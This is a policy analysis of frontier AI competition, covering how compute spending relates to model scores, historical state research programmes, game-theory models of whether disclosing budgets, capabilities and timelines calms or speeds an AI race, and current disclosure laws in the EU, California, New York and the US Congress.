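| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
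| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

xAI used about 86 times as much compute as Moonshot for a similar score. It did get there six months earlier, but OpenAI probably did better a month after Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute.

A final training run is only a small part of what a laboratory spends, so company totals are a useful second check. Anthropic's reported revenue and operating loss imply operating costs of about $12.7 billion for 2025. OpenAI spent about $17.1 billion on computing alone. On February 5, 2026, the two companies released models with almost the same score, 155.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 155.9 for GPT-5.3 Codex.

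Meta spent even more, which brought it back into the leading group but not into first place. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was about $72 billion, though much of that supported its advertising business. It also offered some researchers enormous pay packages after its Llama 4 models disappointed. In April 2026 its Muse Spark scored 155, slightly below models that Google and OpenAI had released in February and March.

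Developers with very little money have not led. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and its best model the following June was six months behind. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models, alongside $285.9 billion of American private investment. The small gap doesn't show that the money was wasted, because a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. Scores of 150 and 158 differ by about 5%, but if the scale started at 100 instead of zero, the same two models would differ by 16%.

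A developer therefore seems to need a great deal of money to join the leading group, but extra money doesn't determine its rank within it. One reason may be that, as Levin and Maas argue, money helps little until researchers know how to divide up a problem. Even if the United States had spent 40% of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932, they write, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935.

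### Advantages that rivals can't copy

A leader can spend its money on things that don't leak to rivals, such as chips and power. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so a rival that raises money in 2027 may find that the leader has already reserved the data centres. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's larger stock of chips would matter more than parity between individual models. A country with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies.

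Reserved compute protects a lead only while compute is scarce. If the shortage ends, the leader is stuck with expensive contracts while newcomers can rent chips cheaply. Export controls can lower rents slightly. The Business Times reported that the rent for an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

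Customers are another advantage. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns in about 14 hours what Z.ai earned in all of 2025, and it can spend that income on its next model. Most of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and followers take about six months to match them. By the time a free equivalent appears, many of Anthropic's customers have moved on to a better model, so a six-month lead may be worth far more than it sounds.

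A funding lead won't last if customers stop wanting the newest model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Kimi K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a general comparison of text answers while costing 40% less. Rivals can reduce the leader's income without reaching the frontier if their models are good enough for most paid work.

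AI that speeds up its own research could make a small lead grow, even if the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz makes a similar point when he writes that "the months are denser now". Suppose a laboratory's capabilities double every year and its rival is six months behind, so the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI shortens the doubling time to three months for both of them, the same six-month lag makes the leader four times as capable.

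The lag in months also grows if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's. Epoch AI considers this likely within a few years, because a company with more compute can run more copies of its best model as researchers. A leader that doesn't release that model gains a further advantage, because rivals can't distil it or use it in their own research.

### When races open up and when they close

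Economists have studied the same question in races for patents. In a 1983 paper, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed that even a tiny lead can decide a race if luck plays no part and each side can see the other's progress. The follower knows that the leader can match every step it takes, so it gives up at once. Followers stay in the race when luck matters or when they have a chance to jump ahead with a discovery of their own.

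Suppose a leader needs two more breakthroughs to win and a follower needs three. If they spend equally, each new breakthrough is equally likely to come from either, and the follower wins if it makes at least three of the next four. Its chance of doing so is 31%. Now suppose the leader spends twice as much and makes two out of every three breakthroughs. The follower's chance falls to 11%. If the follower can draw level by copying one breakthrough, its chance rises to 26%, even though the leader still spends twice as much.

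If winning is worth $100 billion and staying in the race costs the follower $15 billion, a follower with an 11% chance of winning should quit, because that chance is worth only $11 billion. With a 26% chance, it should stay. In this example, the leader's extra money drives out the rival only if the leader can also prevent copying. Once the rival has quit, the leader can spend less and remain ahead.

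Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that leaders tend to try harder than followers, and that both try hardest when they are close. Jennifer Reinganum had described an opposite effect in 1983. A company that already sells a successful product gains less from a new one, because some of the new sales replace its own. This effect probably restrains AI developers very little, since a rival will replace their models within months if they don't.

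AI also differs from a patent race because a company can come second and still make money. Moonshot can sell a cheaper model to people who don't need the best one, and a government that fears falling behind may support a laboratory with no prospect of profit, so few followers will quit. Leads should therefore narrow while the best models are on sale and chips are available to rent, and widen if leaders keep their best models internal or followers can't get enough compute to keep competing.

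### State programmes in a crisis

A government's funding lead depends on tax revenue and on politicians, and a crisis can change both. The research budget may rise at first. In 2009 the American stimulus package gave the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, an extra $10.4 billion. Four years later, with the recession over and Congress fighting about the deficit, automatic cuts took 5% from its budget. A public AI programme may be most at risk during the recovery, when the emergency money has run out but the government still has the debt.

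China may have had a similar experience in the pandemic. Recorded Future found evidence that the Chinese central government's AI spending declined until about 2023, probably partly because of COVID-19. American federal spending on AI and information technology research rose from $8.2 billion in 2021 to $10.4 billion in 2024. The Chinese evidence is patchy, but if it is accurate, the United States widened its public funding lead in those years and got little lasting protection from it, because by January 2025 DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, had almost caught up with American AI developers.

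The Apollo programme to land people on the Moon is the best-documented case of a state's lead peaking and then losing its funding. These are its annual budgets, not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Apollo budget ($bn) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 1963 | 0.62 | 21% |
| 1964 | 2.27 | 77% |
| 1965 | 2.61 | 88% |
| 1966 | 2.97 | 100% |
| 1967 | 2.92 | 98% |
| 1968 | 2.56 | 86% |
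| 1969 | 2.03 | 68% |
| 1970 | 1.69 | 57% |
| 1971 | 0.91 | 31% |
| 1972 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 1973 | 0.06 | 2% |

The first Moon landing came in July 1969, at the start of fiscal 1970, when NASA's budget was already 43% below its peak. Some of the decline came because NASA had finished designing the rockets and spacecraft. But Congress also cut about $500 million from NASA's $5.1 billion request in 1967, as the costs of the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes rose. NASA stopped production of the Saturn V rocket in 1968, and in 1970 it cancelled three planned landings.

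America kept its lead in the Moon race despite budget cuts. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights, and knowing that a landing was possible didn't help the Soviets build a working one. By contrast, an AI leader that cut its budget by 43% would face rivals who can download a model only a few months behind its own.

The Strategic Computing Initiative is closer in subject to advanced AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started it in 1983, partly in response to a Japanese computing programme, and hoped to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The original plan called for $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, but according to Levin and Maas, spending averaged about $100 million a year until 1993. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, doubted that the AI work would lead to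 useful results and cut its funding sharply. Much of the later money went to faster computers.

Levin and Maas think DARPA misjudged how close the field was to its goals. A programme that misses its promises is easy to cut even without a recession or war, and neither caused that cut. A state that funds AI because it expects AGI early risks a similar cut if AGI doesn't arrive on time.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its funding until it had finished its work. It spent about $16 million in 1942, $344 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944 and $611 million in 1945. At its peak it used about 0.4% of national income, the same share as Apollo. Spending fell in 1945 mostly because the large factories were complete.

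The war and fear of a German bomb helped the Manhattan Project keep its funding. Federal spending was so high that the project took only about 1% of it in 1944, and officials hid the money in general army budgets. Only a few leaders in Congress knew what it was for, so nobody could campaign to spend it elsewhere. The secrecy might not have lasted much longer. In March 1945, four months before the first bomb test, James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that the cost was nearing $2 billion with no assurance of a usable weapon.

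The Second World War protected the atomic bomb programme because officials saw the bomb as a weapon for the war they were fighting, but the Vietnam War drained money from the Moon programme, which could do nothing for soldiers. An AI programme with clear military uses would probably keep its funding in a war more easily than one that promised scientific discoveries in ten years. Despite the bomb programme's protected funding, the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, as Asia Society points out, and Soviet spies helped to shorten it.

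### How long each kind of actor could hold a lead

By current measurements, a start-up's technical lead lasts four to eight months, and the company has to regain it with each new model. Its funding lead can last longer. Anthropic has enough cash to survive more than two years without growth, while OpenAI needs new money sooner. A reasonable guess is that a start-up could outspend its rivals for one to three years after investors lost enthusiasm. It could extend that period by raising money before it needs it, signing cancellable contracts, and making its models harder to distil.

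A profitable technology group could probably keep up its spending on AI for five years or more, as Meta did with its virtual-reality division. It would stop when its main business weakened or the people in control changed their minds. Meta's results suggest that such a group can always afford to catch up, though staying ahead also takes good research. Owning chips and data centres, as Google does, would help more than another round of expensive hiring.

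Sovereign funds could in principle wait for decades because they don't have to persuade voters or repay investors, but in practice they depend on oil and gas income and the ruler's wishes. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund wrote down the value of its giant construction projects by about $8 billion in 2024, after rising costs and delays. These funds also mostly buy shares in laboratories run by others. They can keep a developer competing through a bad year, but if its researchers leave, the fund keeps only its shares. Spreading money across several developers, or building data centres that any of them can rent, would make the fund's position safer.

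A state can outspend everyone for a short time. Apollo's budget stayed above two-thirds of its peak for six years, which may be about the limit for a peacetime programme without an emergency. Governments could sustain spending for longer by committing money for several years at once or by tying the programme to defence. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from January 2025, proposed a national infrastructure bank that would use loans and guarantees to attract private capital and rely less on federal budgets. Loans for a half-built data centre are harder for a later Congress to cancel than next year's research grants. But private lenders would want repayment on a schedule, which would put the programme under some of the same pressure as a start-up.

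## Whether disclosure would calm a race or speed it up

Disclosure could slow a race or speed it up. A developer that is behind and sees the leader's budget might try to match it, decide it has no chance of catching up, or find that the leader is spending less than it feared. Most formal research on the question is about what rivals know of each other's abilities, and only a little is about money.

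### The case for openness

A government that can't see a rival's budget has to guess, and a cautious government will guess high. Suppose two governments each spend $10 billion a year on AI and want only to match each other. Neither can rule out that the other spends 50% more than it appears to, so each raises its own budget to $15 billion. The same reasoning takes both budgets to $22.5 billion the next year and nearly $34 billion the year after. Spending has more than tripled, although neither government wanted a lead. If each could have checked the other's budget, both could have stayed at $10 billion.

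The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a broader version of this argument in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals' AI can do or how those rivals intend to use it. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable because states would share the same expectations. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack a rival's AI programme because it wrongly thinks the rival will soon be able to disarm it. He includes transparency among the ways to reassure a state that might otherwise attack.

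Miles Brundage disagrees with Kreps mainly about speed. He argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. He also wants common standards and verification, so he isn't defending secrecy. Companies could compete openly without moving fast, though competitive pressure may make them less willing to disclose information.

### The case against

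A follower that can see the gap also knows how much more it needs to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people compete in a simplified race in which choosing the unsafe option raised a participant's own risk of a setback. Participants who were ahead tended to choose that option less often, while those who fell behind still had a reason to choose it. Appetite for risk didn't fully explain the results, because people also reacted to their opponent's moves.

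If AI developers behave like the players in the experiment, showing everyone the gap would relax the leader and worry the follower. But unlike chief executives, the players don't have to persuade anyone to fund their next move. A real follower might want to respond to a larger rival but be unable to pay for it.

### Safety against speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of the problem. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

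The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if a disaster occurs. If another team wins without a disaster, the payoff is 1 minus the "enmity" between the two teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety.

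Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. The model compares three situations.

In the no-information case, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety from 100% to 99%, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, but it adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay fully safe.

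In the private information case, each team knows only its own capability. With these numbers, its best level of safety is half its capability. A strong team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 80% safety, while a weak team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 20% because it will probably lose unless it takes risks. The average risk of disaster is 33%.

When information is public, each team knows both teams' capabilities, and the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap between them. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level at least 20 percentage points lower than the leader's. If the leader chooses 20% safety, the follower would have to give up safety altogether, which would make victory worthless. If the leader chooses any higher level, the follower could overtake it and still have some chance of success. So the leader chooses 20%. The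 average risk over all possible gaps is 42%.

Whether public information raises the risk depends on the teams' capabilities. With capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, the risk is 20% if each team knows only its own capability and 80% if each knows both. With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.2, knowing both lowers the risk from 50% to 20%, because the leader can see that its lead is large enough to let it be careful.

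The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to calculate the average risk of disaster in four settings.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the second row, skill matters more, and private information becomes much safer because the winner is rarely weak enough to be reckless. Public information also becomes safer, but by less, because two strong teams can still be closely matched. In the third row, skill matters little and the teams mind less if a rival succeeds. Public information is safer than private there, because a follower that knows it is behind can let the leader win.

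In this model, when five teams compete, it makes almost no difference whether they can see each other's capabilities. AI has roughly five frontier developers, so if the model applies, the number of competitors deserves more attention than what they know about each other.

### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with one that allows for luck. They call the strength of a small lead "decisiveness", or m, and the chance of winning with a given lead in score is:

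1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

A lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time if m is 2, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the model becomes the same as the earlier one.

Whether public information is safer than private information depends on how much luck affects the race. For two states with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer when luck matters more (m below about 6) and riskier when it matters less (m above about 6). If luck decides most races, two closely matched states gain little by cutting corners, so knowing that they are close does less harm. Knowing that they are far apart still helps, because it discourages the weaker state from gambling.

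The size of the difference varies. With the same enmity and range of capabilities but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public. In their model, openness therefore does not add a large risk in every decisive race. Higher decisiveness usually raises the risk, whatever the states know.

Nobody can directly measure how decisive a race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will think a race is decisive if they expect fast progress and understand what is needed. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it had become much more secretive and willing to take risks.

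The evidence is mixed on whether a small lead in advanced AI would be decisive. Leaders of AI developers describe a short path to very powerful systems, which makes a small lead seem decisive. But developers have reached similar test scores with very different amounts of compute, and the lead has changed hands within months. If the race is less decisive than its participants believe, openness about capabilities could be safer than they expect. But they will act on what they believe, so the model's finding that openness is safer in a less decisive race may not apply until their beliefs change.

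### What the other models let rivals see

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that agree completely about the benefits and dangers of AGI. Each chooses between careful and accelerated development without seeing the other's choice. Accelerating makes a country more likely to get AGI first, but if either country accelerates, both face added danger.

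Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that develops it first and 40 to the other. If both accelerate or neither does, each has an equal chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance is 70%. The table gives one country's average payoff when the harm from the danger is 10 and when it is 15.

| This country | Rival | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 70 | 70 |
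| Accelerates | Careful | 72 | 67 |
| Careful | Accelerates | 48 | 43 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 60 | 55 |

If the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer to be careful together. Seeing the rival's plan wouldn't change the decision. If the cost is 15, each country does better by doing what its rival does, and it should be careful only if it thinks the rival is at least 80% likely to be careful too. In that case, evidence of the rival's restraint could prevent a race.

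Disclosure about the danger may therefore have to come before disclosure about what each rival is doing. Two countries that put the harm at 10 will race even if they know each other's budgets in full. If they come to agree that it is 15, the budgets become useful evidence. Convincing them isn't simple, since a laboratory's warning can encourage a competitor to accelerate, as Ding shows.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Suppose the danger lowers a country's payoff by 10, there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, and the countries gain nothing from AI before then. Two careful countries still average 70. If one secretly accelerates and is never caught, it averages 72. If the other notices after one round and both accelerate from then on, the cheat averages 61. Even if the secret lasted ten rounds, the cheat would average 68, so slow detection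 is enough to discourage cheating. But if there is a 50% chance of AGI in each round, three rounds of secrecy are enough to make cheating worthwhile.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that the longer two countries pause AI development, the more monitoring the pause needs. Compute keeps growing even while both countries comply, so a country that restarts in secret can advance faster, and the other has less time to react.

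*Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies companies that see each other's progress imperfectly. If the danger is high compared with the profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Because none can be sure that the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping another will give up first. A related model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), assumes that rivals see a company's internal advances only after a delay, when it deploys them. This assumption is close to how AI developers work.

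*The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (2026), by Bruno Biais, Augustin Landier and Xavier Vives, also concerns what happens when rivals see only part of the race. Ding groups it with models of how gaps in what rivals can observe, taken as given, affect risk-taking and restraint.

### The bomber and missile gaps

The Cold War offers a test of whether secrecy leads to overbuilding. In July 1955, Soviet bombers flew over an air show near Moscow, reportedly circling back so that spectators counted some of them twice. American analysts later predicted that the Soviet Union could have as many as 800 long-range bombers by about 1960. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that summer and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 in 1960, while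 the United States eventually built 744 B-52s.

A similar mistake followed with missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give way. Instead, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

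Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by sharing credible information about its forces. That is plausible for the early orders. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, over 95% of them after it learned that the gap was false. Factories, military plans and political promises were already in place, and the United States did not cancel them when it got better information.

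Secret information wasn't enough to calm Congress and voters either. Eisenhower could be fairly calm about the missile gap because U-2 photographs gave him good reason to doubt it, but he didn't publish them, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

Publishing the truth also had drawbacks. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. A year later Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba, and many historians believe he did so partly to make up for that weakness. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The announcement ended any benefit Soviet leaders had got from bluffing, but it didn't cause all of the buildup, since they already knew how few missiles they had.

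Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss cases in which visibility made a race worse. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a capability that the United States had underestimated. Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme higher priority, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a regional race. These cases fit the model well, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they are weaker evidence than a systematic comparison of technology races would be.

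### Companies that learn what others are doing

American officials overestimated Soviet forces, so learning the truth should have led them to spend less. Disclosure should lead companies that underestimate their rivals to spend more, and two experiments suggest that it sometimes does.

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told half of about 3,000 Italian companies how many of their competitors used AI or robotics. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, companies had underestimated that share by about 25 percentage points on average. For each percentage-point rise in the share of competitors they expected to adopt the technologies, companies' own planned use of robotics rose by 0.704 points. Cullen and colleagues found no significant effect on planned AI use, but could not rule out a modest one. AI was newer, and companies may have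 found it harder to judge what a competitor's experiments meant. The study measured only intentions and, as UCLA Anderson Review points out, nobody checked whether the companies carried out their plans.

A later experiment did find an effect on AI investment. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, gave companies accurate figures for AI investment by similar companies at home and abroad. Both figures were higher than the companies had thought, and the companies raised their own planned investment. A one-point rise in the expected share of domestic companies investing in AI raised a company's own expected investment rate by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign companies had no significant effect.

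These were ordinary companies deciding whether to use AI, and they may have learned from the figures that AI was worth buying. Frontier developers already believe that. The experiments are more useful as a warning that disclosure moves people's estimates towards the truth, which can be higher or lower than their guess. A rival that had relied on the public tally of Anthropic's compute commitments in June 2026 would have learned from the leaked draft that it was further behind than it thought. An American official who had assumed the worst about Chinese data centres might learn from a reliable count that there were fewer than they had feared.

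### Capability, spending and dates

The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues are about capability, so they apply most directly to test results, loss curves and demonstrations of unreleased AI models. Publishing such evidence could make two closely matched developers less careful, especially if both think a small lead will be decisive.

Spending is a much rougher guide to capability. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the no-information case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Public budgets could therefore leave everyone unsure who is ahead. Researchers now know more about how compute affects capability, but a published budget still reveals only part of what a developer can do.

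The players in these two models also cannot respond to a rival by raising more money. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each state's resources as fixed, arguing that such races are usually too short for military budgets to grow much. Their model therefore cannot test the main argument against publishing budgets, which is that followers will raise their own. Their results apply to funding only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest for developers that can raise tens of billions of dollars within a year.

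Two papers deal with money more directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it more or less dangerous depending on whether the market is above or below a certain size. *The AI investment race* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, models the race as a contest in spending and finds that companies commit too much capital because the winner takes most of the revenue. Both help to explain how money affects a race, but how rivals react to learning about that money is a separate question.

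Disclosing spending could calm a race because large data centres take years to build. A rival that sees no unusual orders for chips or power can be fairly confident that nobody is about to sprint, and one that does see such orders has some time to respond before the new system is working. It would have much less time if a secret site opened without warning. But disclosure reassures rivals only while nobody is sprinting. Private developers already spend enormous sums, so at present a full set of budgets would be more likely to reassure governments about each other's state programmes than to reassure companies about each other.

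Dates may be the most dangerous of the three to publish. In the RAND model, expecting AGI sooner makes cheating more attractive, because AGI may arrive before anyone notices the cheating. In the model with luck, people who expect fast progress are also more likely to think the race is decisive. An announcement that AGI is two years away could have both effects even if it is wrong.

A developer could calm its rivals by giving a later date for AGI than they feared, provided they believed it. They would have reason to doubt it, because a developer secretly close to AGI would also want to give a late date.

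## How disclosure could be improved

Disclosing a developer's bank balance carries very different risks from disclosing the date of its next training run, so a single rule for both would reveal too much or too little. Disclosure rules need to specify what developers report, who receives the information, how long the delay is and how someone checks it. Existing AI laws specify these details mainly for safety information.

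### What the laws ask for now

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations, or once the developer knows it will. Companies reserve chips for large runs in advance and can often work out the total compute before training begins. The Commission may therefore hear about a run early, though the developer doesn't have to supply a schedule. Developers must also document training time, compute and energy use, and the EU's AI Office can ask for the records.

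A voluntary code of practice comes closer to requiring a timeline. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must explain their assumptions. The estimates go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Neither the Act nor the code requires developers to disclose who funds them.

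The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, relies more on publication. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, with its release date and intended uses, and the largest developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where similar information goes directly to regulators. However, the California report can come out on the day of release, so it need not disclose a developer's timeline in advance.

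New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. It also requires a statement of ownership, so it comes closest of these laws to requiring disclosure of funding. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly listed developer must name only owners of 50% or more.

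Anthropic went public six weeks before the law takes effect, so it will probably have no owners to report. Federal rules already make most holdings above 5% in listed companies public, so little information is lost. OpenAI is still private and will have to name its large owners. But the statement contains no amounts, and it leaves out lenders and suppliers of cloud credits unless they also own shares. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it is unclear from the law whether the public will also see the owners.

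The federal government relies mostly on requests. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Officials would learn a release date about a month ahead, long after training began. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish the text (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

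On July 23, representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would classify AI developers by their spending and revenue (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, a "large" developer is one that spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years. A "very large" developer spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion over the same period (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

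Large developers would register with a new official in the Commerce Department, who would keep a public registry. The summary doesn't mention any requirement to publish the amount each developer spends. If the registry showed each developer's tier, readers could see whether its spending had passed $1 billion or $10 billion.

The bill would also override state laws on transparency about catastrophic risk, which could put New York's ownership statement in doubt. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

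### The compute reports that Washington abandoned

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about "ongoing or planned" training of models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and about the location and computing power of very large clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government gather information about industries that matter for defence.

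In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would have declared the training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions in confidence. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to have to report and estimated that the paperwork would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is roughly two months' work for one person at each company, so the amount of paperwork was a weak objection. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

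The proposal didn't cover funding, but it handled timing and confidentiality well, because companies would have given the bureau their training schedules up to six months early without revealing them to competitors. It was weaker on verification, since the bureau would have relied largely on the companies' answers, though it could have compared the cluster reports with chip sales.

### Accounts for very large private companies

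In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini, a writer on Substack, proposes extending the disclosure rules for public companies to large private ones. Whether a private company must follow these rules now depends mostly on its number of registered shareholders. Moini points out that a company with 200 institutional holders and a valuation of $500 billion could still fall below the threshold. Moini would add triggers based on size, such as valuation, revenue, capital raised or number of employees. A company that met one would have to publish audited accounts and important contracts, but wouldn't have to list its shares on an exchange.

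Judged by the four questions, this proposal would do a lot to improve disclosure of funding but almost nothing for timelines. The public would receive accounts within about 45 days of the end of each quarter and 90 days of the end of each year, and outside auditors would examine the annual accounts.

Which companies had to disclose would depend on the measure of size Congress picked. A valuation can jump overnight when a few investors agree on a price, and a company near the limit could delay a new valuation by borrowing instead of selling shares. A revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that has nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap because its tiers require both spending and revenue. A developer could spend $10 billion without sales and stay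 out of both tiers.

Spending on AI development would be a better trigger for disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this spending as money paid or owed for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The total includes spending by affiliates, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting itself into several companies.

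A spending threshold of $1 billion over three years would also spare small firms the cost of compliance. In 2011 a task force on public offerings estimated that staying compliant as a public company cost about $1.5 million a year. If that figure is now $5 million, compliance would add 1.5% to the spending of a developer that has just reached the threshold, which averages about $333 million a year. For a start-up with an annual budget of $10 million, compliance would take half the budget.

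Size triggers would miss some foreign developers. A developer based in California couldn't escape just by registering in Bermuda, because the SEC treats a foreign company as American if US residents hold most of its shares and its managers, assets or business are mainly in the United States. It would also have to move its staff and chips abroad, or find mostly foreign owners. But DeepSeek, which has few if any American shareholders, would not be covered. The EU and New York partly avoid this problem by covering models offered in their markets, so a developer can escape their rules only by giving up customers there.

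### AI reporting under securities law

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, proposes a fuller programme. The SEC would first issue guidance on which AI risks companies have to report. It would then add an AI item to Form 8-K, which companies file within four business days of an important event, and an AI section to the annual report. That section would describe who oversees AI, how the company tests it, and whether the company depends on a single cloud company or outside model.

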